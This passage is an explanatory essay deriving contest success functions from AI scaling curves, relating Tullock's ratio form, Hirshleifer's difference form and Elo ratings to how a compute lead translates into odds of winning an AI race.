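# How returns to compute determine the odds of winning an AI race

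## Contest success functions, ratings and scaling curves

Suppose two developers are each building an AI system, and one buys twice as much compute (the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model) as the other. The better system wins a prize that only one developer can have, such as a defence contract or first place in a market. What chance does the developer with more compute have of winning?

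Economists model the odds of winning with a contest success function, a formula that gives each contestant's probability of winning as a function of everyone's effort or spending. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to a production function, the formula for how a firm's inputs become output, except that a contest success function yields probabilities and one side's input lowers the other side's chance of winning. Economists have applied such functions to advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars. Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that where contestants can divide the prize, the probability can instead represent a contestant's share of it. The formulas therefore also cover a market that two developers split.

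### The ratio form and the difference form

The older of the two standard formulas comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, whose *Efficient Rent Seeking* appeared in 1980. Rent-seeking is spending money to obtain a favour instead of producing something. In Tullock's game, which Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) restate in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, two players bid for a political favour of known value. The higher bidder does not always get it, because the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids imperfectly. Write C1 and C2 for the two efforts, which in an AI race are the amounts of compute. The first player's chance of winning is

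C1^r / (C1^r + C2^r)

This is called the ratio form because dividing top and bottom by C2^r leaves an expression in which the efforts appear only as C1/C2. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, which Hirshleifer calls the "mass effect parameter". Suppose the developers buy 200 and 100 units of compute. With r = 1, the larger spender wins with probability 200/300, or 67%. With r = 3, its odds of winning are 2^3 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

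Multiplying both budgets by ten doesn't change either side's odds of winning under Tullock's formula. Stergios Skaperdas used this property as an axiom when he derived the formula in 1996, as Yu (2026) recounts in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*. The property also lets a modeller count compute in operations, chips or dollars and get the same answer, as long as both sides pay the same price.

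Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form. First, a contestant that spends nothing is certain to lose, however little the rival spends, whereas a nation that surrenders rarely loses everything, because the victor must spend resources to find and extract the spoils. Yu's formulas fix this by adding a fixed headstart to each contestant's effort. Second, he argued that in battle the big gain comes when an army goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so returns to effort should increase up to parity. In the ratio form they stop increasing sooner. With r = 3 and a rival at 100 units, they stop at about 79 units, where the chance of winning is one in three. With r at 1 or below, they diminish from the start.

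Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form:

1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 - C1)))

Here exp is the exponential function and k sets how much each unit of lead counts. Jia and colleagues list the same formula under the name "logit". With k = 0.02 and budgets of 200 and 100, the exponential term is exp(-2), about 0.135, and the larger spender wins 88% of the time. The ratio form with r = 3 gives almost the same result for these budgets, but the two formulas quickly diverge at others.

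| Compute of the two developers | First developer's chance, ratio form (r = 3) | First developer's chance, difference form (k = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 89% | 88% |
| 1,100 and 1,000 | 57% | 88% |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 0 and 100 | 0% | 12% |

In the difference form, the value of k also depends on the units. If spending is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, k must be multiplied by a thousand to give the same odds.

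Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes under near-ideal conditions, with an open battlefield and full information, and the difference form to suit wars with sanctuaries, poor information and a victor who tires. This is sensible advice about armies, but it gives a modeller little help in choosing between the forms when the effort is compute.

Both formulas belong to a family that Jia and colleagues call additive. An increasing function f converts each contestant's effort C into a strength f(C). The first contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, f(C1) / (f(C1) + f(C2)). Setting f(C) = C^r gives the ratio form, and f(C) = exp(kC) gives the difference form.

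The all-pay auction is a limiting case of the ratio form, which gives the first contestant's chance of winning as 1 / (1 + (C2/C1)^r). If the first contestant spends more, C2/C1 is below one, so (C2/C1)^r approaches zero as r rises, and the chance of winning approaches one. A developer with a 10% lead in compute wins 52% of the time when r = 1, 72% when r = 10 and 99.99% when r = 100. In the limit, the highest spender wins with certainty, equal spenders have equal chances, and everyone pays their bid whether they win or not. Tullock considered this case, according to Baye and colleagues. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations of military combat, in which the larger effective force always wins, amount to the same limit. As r falls towards zero, spending matters less and each contestant's chance of winning approaches 50%.

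### Strength and the Elo scale

Statisticians reached the same share-of-strength formula while trying to estimate how good players were from records of who beat whom, often with no measure of effort. Ernst Zermelo published the method in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength and sets the chance that one player beats another to the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. A player of strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of beating a player of strength 1.

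The odds of winning are therefore the ratio of the two strengths, so doubling everybody's strength changes no prediction. Because the odds are ratios, they multiply along a chain, as *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) sets out. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 2 to 1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6 to 1 favourite over C. Real contests can break this rule. Fang and colleagues note that no list of strengths can reproduce the results of rock-paper-scissors, because each option beats one option and loses to another.

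The natural logarithm of a player's strength, called skill and written s, is often easier to work with than strength itself. The chance that player 1 beats player 2 is then 1 / (1 + exp(-(s1 - s2))), which depends only on the gap in skill. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. It is also the cumulative curve of the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped much like the normal but has heavier tails, so extreme values are more likely. We can therefore read the Bradley–Terry model as one in which each player's performance is skill plus luck, the better performance wins, and the difference in luck follows a logistic distribution. Some variants use the normal distribution instead. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes the usual preference for the logistic partly to its heavier tails, which fit real data better, and partly to easier computation.

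Most people who have met the Bradley–Terry model have met it as the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The formula, as it appears in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) (FIDE is the international chess federation), gives player A, with rating RA, an expected score against player B of

1 / (1 + 10^((RB - RA)/400))

The expected score counts a draw as half a win. Where draws cannot happen it is simply the chance of winning.

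The link to strength takes a few lines of algebra. According to the Elo formula, the odds of A beating B are 10^((RA - RB)/400). According to the Bradley–Terry model, the same odds are A's strength divided by B's. Setting the two equal, taking base-10 logarithms and multiplying by 400 gives

RA - RB = 400 log10(strength of A) - 400 log10(strength of B)

A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant that is the same for every player. The constant does not affect any prediction, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) leaves it out. One unit of skill on the natural-logarithm scale equals 400/ln(10), or about 174, Elo points.

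A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance, and a 100-point lead means 64%. The choice of 400 is a historical accident. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explains that the US Chess Federation already used classes of players that were 200 points wide. Dividing by 400 makes a 200-point lead worth 76%, conveniently close to three in four. FIDE (2023) describes the scale as arbitrary in its rating regulations.

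AI researchers now use the scale as well. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) had AI models design robots that try to push each other off a platform in a physics simulator, and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. GPT-6 Astra came first with 1539, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 1310 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1223. The 229-point gap between the top two corresponds to a strength ratio of 10^(229/400), or about 3.7, which gives Astra's robot an expected score of 79% against Fable's. The strength ratio of Fable's robot to Flash's is about 1.65. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 6.2 for Astra over Flash, which matches the ratio calculated from their 316-point gap.

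### Scaling curves and effective compute

Ratings like these rank the contestants without relating their strength to what their developers spent. To relate the two, a modeller needs a scaling curve, which is a graph or fitted formula of performance against a resource such as training data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or compute. The best-known scaling curves are for language models. As Neumann and Gros summarise the early work, a model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of each of these resources when the others are not the bottleneck. The curve for compute assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget.

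Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is not quite the same as spending, because a dollar buys more FLOP as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this hardware progress from algorithmic progress, which increases the performance gained from each FLOP.

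Effective compute combines a developer's compute and its algorithmic improvements in a single number. It is the developer's actual compute multiplied by what *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls the compute-equivalent gain of its algorithms, measured against some agreed older algorithm. The gain is the compute used in a training run with the older algorithm divided by the compute the newer one needs to match it. If the newer algorithm needs only a tenth as much compute, the gain is 10.

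Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model, but estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example at the threefold rate, in which a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts growth in hardware and algorithms together, and put the increase in effective compute for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, at more than tenfold a year.

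That range would matter a good deal in a race. If two developers have identical chips but one is a year ahead in algorithms, the leader has three times as much effective compute at the low end of the range and sixty times as much at the high end. Under the ratio form with r = 1, its chance of winning is 75% in the first case and 98% in the second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also stresses that some improvements can help more in large training runs than in small ones. A gain measured on small models may therefore be wrong for a frontier run.

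Scaling curves also differ in shape, and the simplest way to compare their shapes is by the effect of doubling compute. The table shows this effect for four imaginary systems that all start at 100 Elo points.

| Shape of the skill curve | Starting compute | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Linear | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
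| Rising power law (β = 0.5) | 100 | 141 | 200 | 283 | 400 |
| Saturating power law (α = 0.5, ceiling 400) | 100 | 188 | 250 | 294 | 325 |

Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points if returns are logarithmic, but twice as many as the previous doubling if returns are linear, because each extra unit of compute then adds the same number of points.

Under a rising power law, s = bC^β with β between 0 and 1, each doubling of compute multiplies skill by 2^β, which is 1.41 in the table. Each extra unit of compute adds less skill than the one before, yet the gain per doubling grows (41 points, then 59, then 83). Under a saturating power law, s = S - AC^(-α), skill approaches a ceiling S. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to S, 29% in the table, so the gain per doubling shrinks.

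The term "power law" can mislead readers who compare these literatures. Elo is a logarithm of strength, so if a system's strength grows as a power of compute, its Elo rating grows with the logarithm of compute. Neumann and Gros remark that earlier researchers had power laws in their data on game-playing systems but did not recognise them because they had plotted Elo.

Anyone who models an AI race has to choose a contest success function, the formula for each side's chance of winning, before asking how much a lead in compute helps or how much each side will spend. Scaling curves measure how performance improves with compute, so they are a natural source of evidence about which function to choose. Using them this way requires a rule for deriving the function from the shape of the curve.

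## Deriving the chance of winning from the returns to compute

The skill-plus-luck reading of the Bradley–Terry model provides such a rule. Jia and colleagues review work that derives contest success functions from noisy performance in this way, usually with luck acting on effort directly. An AI race has an intermediate step, because developers turn compute into skill and then compete with that skill.

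*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) models armies in the same two steps. An ordinary production function turns soldiers, weapons and logistics into military capacity, and a contest function turns the two sides' capacities into each side's odds of winning. For AI developers, the scaling curve is the production function.

### From skill to strength

Let s(C) be the skill that a developer gets from C units of compute. The first developer wins if

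s(C1) + luck1 > s(C2) + luck2

which rearranges to

luck2 - luck1 < s(C1) - s(C2)

In other words, the first developer wins whenever its rival's advantage in luck is smaller than its own lead in skill. Only the difference in luck matters. Assume that this difference follows a logistic distribution centred on zero with scale σ, as it does, for example, when each side's luck is an independent draw from the same type I extreme value distribution. A larger σ means that luck counts for more. The chance that a logistic variable of this kind falls below x is 1 / (1 + exp(-x/σ)), so the first developer's chance of winning is

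1 / (1 + exp(-(s(C1) - s(C2))/σ))

Multiplying top and bottom by exp(s(C1)/σ) gives

exp(s(C1)/σ) / (exp(s(C1)/σ) + exp(s(C2)/σ))

This is the share-of-strength formula f(C1) / (f(C1) + f(C2)), with strength

f(C) = exp(s(C)/σ)

A modeller who knows the skill curve and the amount of luck can therefore write down the contest success function. Conversely, under logistic noise, s(C) = σ ln f(C), so anyone who assumes a particular f implicitly assumes a particular skill curve.

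The scale σ depends on the units of skill. It equals 1 if skill is the natural logarithm of strength, and about 174 points on the Elo scale. A developer that leads by σ wins 73% of the time. Since only s/σ enters the formula, halving the noise changes the odds as much as doubling every gap in skill.

### Substituting the four curves

Start with logarithmic returns, s = a + b ln C. Strength is then

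f(C) = exp(a/σ) × exp((b/σ) ln C) = exp(a/σ) × C^(b/σ)

The factor exp(a/σ) multiplies both developers' strengths, so it cancels, leaving Tullock's ratio form with r = b/σ. The contest's decisiveness, r, can therefore be high either because compute adds a lot of skill or because luck plays little part. An r of 1 corresponds to a gain of about 120 Elo points per doubling of compute. The imaginary logarithmic system in the earlier table, which gained 100 points per doubling, has r = 0.83.

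With linear returns, s = a + bC, the constant a cancels again and strength is proportional to exp(bC/σ). This is Hirshleifer's difference form with k = b/σ. Jia and Skaperdas point out that the difference and ratio forms are the same up to a logarithmic transformation. Replacing C with ln C in the difference form gives the ratio form, because exp(k ln C) = C^k.

For rising power-law returns, s = bC^β with β between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is

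1 / (1 + exp((b/σ)(C2^β - C1^β)))

For saturating power-law returns, s = S - AC^(-α), it is

1 / (1 + exp((A/σ)(C1^(-α) - C2^(-α))))

The ceiling S drops out because both developers face the same one, so its height does not affect their odds. The odds depend on how far below the ceiling each developer still is.

### Why the power laws give neither standard form

The last two formulas don't look like Tullock's or Hirshleifer's, but they might be the same formulas rearranged. We can rule this out by checking how the odds respond when both budgets change. Tullock's ratio form gives the same odds if both developers multiply their compute by the same number (scale invariance, or homogeneity of degree zero), and Hirshleifer's difference form gives the same odds if both add the same amount (translation invariance). A formula with neither property can't be rearranged into either form.

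Take scale invariance. Under rising power-law returns, the logarithm of the first developer's odds is (b/σ)(C1^β - C2^β). If both developers multiply their compute by t, a factor of t^β comes out of the bracket:

(b/σ)((tC1)^β - (tC2)^β) = t^β × (b/σ)(C1^β - C2^β)

A tenfold increase in both developers' compute multiplies the log-odds by 10^β, so the leader's advantage grows. Under saturating returns, scaling both developers' compute by t multiplies the log-odds by t^(-α), so the leader's advantage shrinks. The odds stay the same only if the two developers started out equal.

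Now add D units to both budgets, with the first developer ahead. Under rising power-law returns the gap in skill becomes b((C1 + D)^β - (C2 + D)^β). Its rate of change as D increases is

bβ((C1 + D)^(β-1) - (C2 + D)^(β-1))

This is negative because β - 1 is below zero and C1 is the larger budget. The saturating curve also flattens as compute grows, so the extra D units again add more skill to the trailing developer than to the leader. In both cases the odds move towards even. Neither power law has either property, so neither gives the ratio form or the difference form.

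### How the two properties single out their forms

The argument also runs in the other direction. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the standard forms from axioms, which are general conditions that a contest might satisfy. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists five of them:

- **Probability:** the contestants' chances are never negative and sum to one.
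- **Monotonicity:** more effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others' chances.
- **Anonymity:** if two contestants swap efforts, they swap chances.
- **Consistency:** if some contestants drop out, the remaining ones keep the same chances relative to each other.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** in a contest among some of the contestants, the efforts of those outside it make no difference.

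Suppose three developers have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning. If the third withdraws, consistency requires the other two's chances to rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

*Foundations for Contest Success Functions* (Corchón and Dahm, 2008) summarises the result that the five axioms together are equivalent to the share-of-strength formula with the same function f for everybody. Adding scale invariance leaves only Tullock's form, while adding translation invariance instead leaves only Hirshleifer's.

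Logistic noise already supplies the share-of-strength formula for two developers, so here only the last step needs a proof. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, use the necessary functional equations for a related family. Under scale invariance, for every t,

s(tC1) - s(tC2) = s(C1) - s(C2)

and therefore

s(tC1) - s(C1) = s(tC2) - s(C2)

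Multiplying compute by t raises skill by the same amount, g(t), however much compute a developer starts with. Multiplying compute by t and then by u is the same as multiplying it by tu, so g(tu) = g(t) + g(u). The only increasing functions with this property are positive multiples of the logarithm, so the skill curve is s(C) = s(1) + b ln C, where b is a positive constant.

Under translation invariance, the gain in skill g(D) from adding D units of compute is the same however much compute a developer starts with. Adding D units and then E units must also give the same gain as adding D + E at once. This gives the matching equation g(D + E) = g(D) + g(E), whose only increasing solution is g(D) = bD, so skill must be linear in compute.

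The share-of-strength formula is essential to this result. Scale invariance without it allows other formulas, and Cubel and Sanchez-Pages characterise some of them. In their family, a gap in skill adds directly to the chance of winning instead of to the log-odds, until the chance reaches 0 or 1. Suppose that each doubling of a developer's lead adds one sixth to its chance. A developer with twice its rival's compute then wins with probability 2/3, exactly as in the ratio form with r = 1. At eight times the rival's compute, however, it is certain to win, whereas Tullock's formula gives it 8/9. Both contests have logarithmic returns and both are scale invariant, but they differ in how a gap in skill becomes a chance of winning. (Some economists reserve the name "difference form" for formulas like this one and call Hirshleifer's the logit.)

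Neither invariance property is obviously right for compute. Hwang illustrates the choice with soldiers. Suppose two fighters beat one with probability p. Under the difference form, 1,001 fighters also beat 1,000 with probability p, while under the ratio form, 2,000 beat 1,000 with probability p. Hwang notes that someone could reasonably reject both results, because in larger armies one extra fighter matters less and a two-to-one advantage matters more. Rising power-law returns produce both of these effects.

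In a 2000 article quoted by Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, Hirshleifer later conceded that his formula looks bad for nearly equal armies, because it gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same chance of winning as 3 against 2. He thought that any reasonable allowance for randomness would give the weaker side a better chance in the larger battle. Any skill curve with diminishing returns to compute meets this requirement, including the logarithm and both power laws.

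### One family for all four curves

A single formula covers all four cases:

s(C) = b(C^β - 1)/β

Statisticians know it as the Box-Cox transformation. Subtracting 1 and dividing by β looks fussy, but it lets β pass smoothly through zero.

- At β = 1 the formula is bC - b, which is linear.
- With β between 0 and 1 it is (b/β)C^β minus a constant, a rising power law.
- As β approaches 0 it approaches b ln C. To see this, write C^β as exp(β ln C), which is close to 1 + β ln C when β is small. Subtracting 1 and dividing by β leaves ln C.
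- With β negative, write β = -α. The formula becomes b/α - (b/α)C^(-α), a saturating power law with A = b/α.

The constants only shift skill, which doesn't affect the odds and can't be detected from wins and losses, so the family contains every case up to such a shift. The ratio form is the boundary between curves that rise as a power of compute and curves that approach a ceiling.

*Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) derives the same family in a different way, using the exponent ρ = 1 - β. If the second developer adds one unit of compute, the first must add (C1/C2)^ρ units to keep the odds unchanged, because both must gain the same amount of skill and the slope of the skill curve is bC^(β-1). For each unit its rival adds, a developer with 200 units facing a rival with 100 must add 1 unit under linear returns, 1.41 with β = 0.5, 2 under logarithmic returns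 and 2.83 with β = -0.5. Hwang calls this property a constant elasticity of augmentation and uses the family to study how countries divide their resources between arms and production.

With a family of forms, we can use data to estimate which member fits best. Hwang fitted the family to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of soldiers on each side as effort, and estimated ρ at 1.125 with a standard error of 0.216. In terms of β, this is -0.125, with a 95% range of roughly -0.55 to 0.30. The battles are therefore compatible with the ratio form, and with a mild power law on either side of it, but not with the difference form. Even so, the ratio form predicted the winner only slightly more often, in 67.6% of the battles compared with 65.4% for the difference form. We can apply Hwang's method to compute, but not the results from these battles.

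*New contest success functions* (2014) connects the two standard forms in another way, by characterising the formulas that satisfy a mixture of scale and translation invariance. One natural mixture leaves the odds unchanged when each contestant's effort C increases by a common multiple of μC + (1 - μ), with μ between 0 and 1. The increase is proportional to effort at μ = 1 and equal for everybody at μ = 0. Repeating the argument for scale invariance with μC + (1 - μ) in place of C gives strength as a power of C + h, where h = (1 - μ)/μ, which is the ratio form with the headstart described earlier. Skill is then close to linear in compute while compute is small compared with h, and close to logarithmic once compute is large. A scaling curve might well change shape like this, and a single value of β would not capture it.

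### Local decisiveness

In the ratio form, a 1% increase in a developer's compute raises its odds of winning by about r percent at any scale, where r is the exponent. For the other curves, this percentage varies with the level of compute.

The logarithm of the first developer's odds is (s(C1) - s(C2))/σ. If C1 rises by 1%, it rises by C1/100 units, and skill rises by about s'(C1) × C1/100, where s' is the slope of the skill curve. Dividing by σ gives the change in the log-odds. The percentage change in the odds for a 1% change in compute is therefore

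r(C) = C s'(C)/σ

This is the local decisiveness. It depends only on the developer's own compute, because the rival's skill is a separate term that doesn't change.

| Returns to compute | Skill s(C) | Strength f(C), without constants | Contest success function | Local decisiveness r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | a + b ln C | C^(b/σ) | Ratio form | b/σ, constant |
| Linear | a + bC | exp(bC/σ) | Difference form | bC/σ, proportional to C |
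| Rising power law | bC^β | exp(bC^β/σ) | Neither | βbC^β/σ, rising |
| Saturating power law | S - AC^(-α) | exp(-AC^(-α)/σ) | Neither | αAC^(-α)/σ, falling |

For the single family above, all four entries in the last column reduce to r(C) = (b/σ)C^β, so each doubling of compute multiplies local decisiveness by 2^β.

Local decisiveness, r(C), describes the effect of small changes in compute, but it also determines the odds for large leads. A developer with C1 units of compute against a rival with C2 has odds of winning of (C1/C2)^m, where m is the logarithmic-scale average of r(C) between the two budgets. Over a narrow enough range, any skill curve therefore gives nearly the same odds as Tullock's formula, though the exponent that fits that range may be wrong elsewhere.

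Local decisiveness also determines where diminishing returns set in, which Hirshleifer wanted to happen only at parity. Differentiating the chance of winning twice shows that, for the single family, increasing returns stop when the chance reaches

(1/2) × (1 - (1 - β)/r(C))

When β = 1, the turning point comes at a one-half chance of winning, which is parity, as Hirshleifer intended. When β = 0 and r = 3, it comes at one third, which agrees with the ratio form. If β is below 1, any turning point comes before parity. Wherever r(C) is less than 1 - β, returns to compute are diminishing whatever the rival spends.

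### Four curves that agree at one point

Suppose a modeller's only observation is that a developer with 100 units of compute beats one with 50 units two times in three. All four shapes can fit this. The odds are 2 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 2, or 0.693, and one constant in each curve must be chosen to give that value. This example uses β = 0.5 for the rising power law and α = 0.5 for the saturating one.

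- **Logarithmic:** 2^r = 2, so r = 1 and f(C) = C.
- **Linear:** 50k = 0.693, so k = 0.01386 and f(C) = exp(0.01386C).
- **Rising power law:** the square roots of 100 and 50 differ by 2.929, and 0.693/2.929 is 0.2367, so f(C) = exp(0.2367C^0.5).
- **Saturating power law:** the reciprocals of those square roots differ by 0.04142, and 0.693/0.04142 is 16.73, so f(C) = exp(-16.73C^(-0.5)).

The table gives the chance of winning for the developer with more compute.

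| Compute of the two developers | Logarithmic | Linear | Rising power law | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 150 and 100 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 63.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 and 500 | 66.7% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| 1,050 and 1,000 | 51.2% | 66.7% | 54.6% | 50.3% |
| 10 and 5 | 66.7% | 51.7% | 55.5% | 90.0% |
| 100 and 0 | 100% | 80.0% | 91.4% | 100% |

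Near the observation, the curves are hard to tell apart. At 150 units against 100, they give chances of winning within about nine percentage points of each other, and it would take many contests to distinguish 60% from 63%. At 1,000 units against 500, the leader's chances range from near-certain victory to little better than even odds, depending on the curve. The order reverses at small scale. With 10 units against 5, the saturating curve gives the leader the best odds, because that curve is steepest there.

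The last row is relevant to Hirshleifer's complaint that, in the ratio form, a contestant who spends nothing must lose. The saturating curve has the same feature, since skill falls without limit as compute approaches zero. Linear and rising power-law returns start from a finite level of skill, so a developer with no compute still has a 20% chance of winning under linear returns and about a 9% chance under rising power-law returns.

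The saturating curve also limits how far a developer can raise its chance of winning by buying compute. Against a rival with 100 units, even unlimited compute raises the chance to only 84%, because the rival is already close to the ceiling. Against a rival with 1,000 units, the limit is 63%. Under the other three curves, a developer with enough compute can bring its chance as close to 100% as it likes.

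The local decisiveness of the four curves shows how they come apart.

| Compute | Logarithmic | Linear | Rising power law | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.9 | 3.74 | 0.26 |

The calibration makes all four average 1 between 50 and 100 units, and each passes through 1 at around 70 units. A modeller who fitted the ratio form in that range would get r = 1 whichever curve was true. At 1,000 units, that estimate would be too low by a factor of about 14 if returns were linear and too high by a factor of about four if they followed the saturating curve.

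Developers' effective compute tends to grow during an AI race, so this kind of error matters in practice. Suppose both developers keep the same chips but adopt algorithmic improvements that triple their effective compute in a year, the low end of the estimates given earlier. Their effective compute rises from 100 and 50 to 300 and 150, so the leader still has twice as much. Under logarithmic returns, the leader still wins 67% of the time. Its chance rises to 89% under linear returns and 77% under the rising power law, and falls to 60% under the saturating one. Shared progress leaves the odds unchanged only if returns are logarithmic or the developers have equal effective compute.

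The gap in compute between the data and the contest of interest therefore matters as much as how well a curve fits the data. A value of r measured in small training runs can be used for large ones if returns are logarithmic over the whole range. Otherwise, it needs a correction that depends on β.

### Two meanings of "power law"

The phrase "power law" can refer to two different claims about compute, and they lead to different contest success functions.

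A power law in strength means that f(C) is proportional to C^r. As explained earlier, this is equivalent to logarithmic returns in skill, so the contest has the ratio form. Neumann and Gros use "power law" in this sense. If a system's Elo rating grows as c log10 C, its strength grows as C^(c/400). They write the expected score of a system with compute C1 against a rival with compute C2 as 1 / (1 + (C2/C1)^(c/400)). Their formula is the same as Tullock's with r = c/400, although it comes from the study of game-playing programs rather than economics.

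If skill follows a power law, s(C) itself contains a power of C, as in bC^β or S - AC^(-α). Strength is then the exponential of an expression containing that power, so the contest has neither standard form.

The same exponent gives different odds of winning depending on whether it applies to strength or to skill. Suppose a developer has four times its rival's compute. If strength grows as C^0.5, the developer has twice the rival's strength and wins 67% of the time at any scale. If skill grows as C^0.5, the developer has twice the rival's skill, so its strength is the square of the rival's and its chance of winning rises with scale. On the rising curve calibrated above, it wins 91% of the time with 400 units of compute against 100, and 99.9% of the time with 4,000 against 1,000.

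When compute is on a logarithmic axis, a straight line on a scaling plot supports the ratio form only if the vertical axis shows Elo, log-odds or the logarithm of strength. A power law in strength is straight on such a plot. A rising power law in skill bends upwards on an Elo plot, but is straight if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of skill, measured from the right zero point. Language-model researchers usually plot the logarithm of loss, and a power law in loss has no implication for the odds until someone specifies how loss translates into skill.

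## What the noise assumption adds and what win records can reveal

The derivations of the ratio and difference forms assumed that the difference in luck has a logistic distribution. With a different distribution, logarithmic returns don't give Tullock's formula and linear returns don't give Hirshleifer's.

### Where logistic noise comes from

The usual derivation of the difference form gives each developer an independent shock from the type I extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution. Jia and colleagues credit this derivation to the economist Daniel McFadden, who worked out the consequences of that assumption in 1974.

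In units where σ = 1, a shock of this kind falls below z with probability exp(-exp(-z)). Adding skill s shifts the distribution, so a developer's performance falls below z with probability

exp(-f × exp(-z))

where f = exp(s) is the developer's strength. Now convert each performance Y into a time, T = exp(-Y), so that a better performance means an earlier time. The chance that T is later than t works out as exp(-ft), which is also the chance that a radioactive atom with decay rate f survives past t. The contest is now between two atoms, and the first to decay wins. While both are intact, each one's chance of decaying in the next instant is proportional to its rate. Whenever the first decay comes, the winner is therefore the first developer with probability f1/(f1 + f2), which is the share-of-strength formula.

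Luck may have this shape because the extreme-value distribution describes the best of many attempts, as *Unifying Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2007) points out. If a contestant makes n draws from it, the best draw falls below z only if all n do, which has probability exp(-n × exp(-z)). Making n draws is therefore equivalent to making one draw with ln n added to skill. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution, and from many others, also approaches this shape. Fu and Lu's examples are weightlifters, whose best lift counts, and architects who enter only their best idea in a competition. Similarly, an AI developer may train several candidate models and release only the best one.

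### Normal noise

If luck is instead the sum of many small independent influences, the normal distribution is the natural choice. The first developer's chance of winning is then Φ((s1 - s2)/τ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of the difference in luck. Economists call this the probit form. With logarithmic returns, s = a + b ln C, it becomes

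Φ((b/τ) × ln(C1/C2))

The odds still depend only on the ratio of the two budgets, but the formula differs from Tullock's. The table compares the two formulas, with the constants chosen so that the side with twice the compute wins two times in three.

| Leader's compute relative to its rival's | Logistic noise (Tullock, r = 1) | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 times | 80.0% | 80.6% |
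| 8 times | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| 64 times | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,024 times | 99.9% | 99.999% |

Logistic and normal noise give nearly the same odds for the leads that rival developers are likely to have, but very different odds when one developer is far behind. A developer with 1/1,024 of its rival's compute wins about once in 1,000 contests under logistic noise and about once in 120,000 under normal noise.

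Logistic noise is also more convenient than normal noise because local decisiveness, the percentage change in a developer's odds when its compute rises by 1%, depends only on that developer's own compute. With normal noise, it depends on the rival's compute too. In this example, it is about 1 when the budgets are equal and about 1.8 for a developer with 64 times its rival's compute.

The two distributions are hard to tell apart using win records. Even a modeller who knew the skill curve exactly would need about 21,000 contests at a fourfold lead before the gap between 80.0% and 80.6% reached two standard errors. At a 64-fold lead, about 550 would be enough. Jia and colleagues recount attempts by psychologists and statisticians to distinguish the two. A 1965 comparison on several data sets favoured normal noise, while a 1966 comparison favoured logistic noise on all six of its data sets. A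 later survey concluded that a decisive test would require an unrealistic amount of data.

### Multiplicative luck and the third contestant

Tullock's formula also has a derivation in which luck multiplies effort. *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) sets performance equal to C × luck, where luck has what Jia calls the inverse exponential distribution. The chance that luck falls below any positive z is exp(-αz^(-r)). The contestants' chances of winning then follow Tullock's formula with exponent r.

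This derivation contains a logarithmic skill curve, although it has no explicit term for skill. Taking logarithms doesn't change who wins, and it turns C × luck into ln C + ln(luck). The logarithm of inverse exponential luck has the extreme-value distribution with scale 1/r. So this is the earlier derivation with b = 1 and σ = 1/r, and r = b/σ gives the right exponent.

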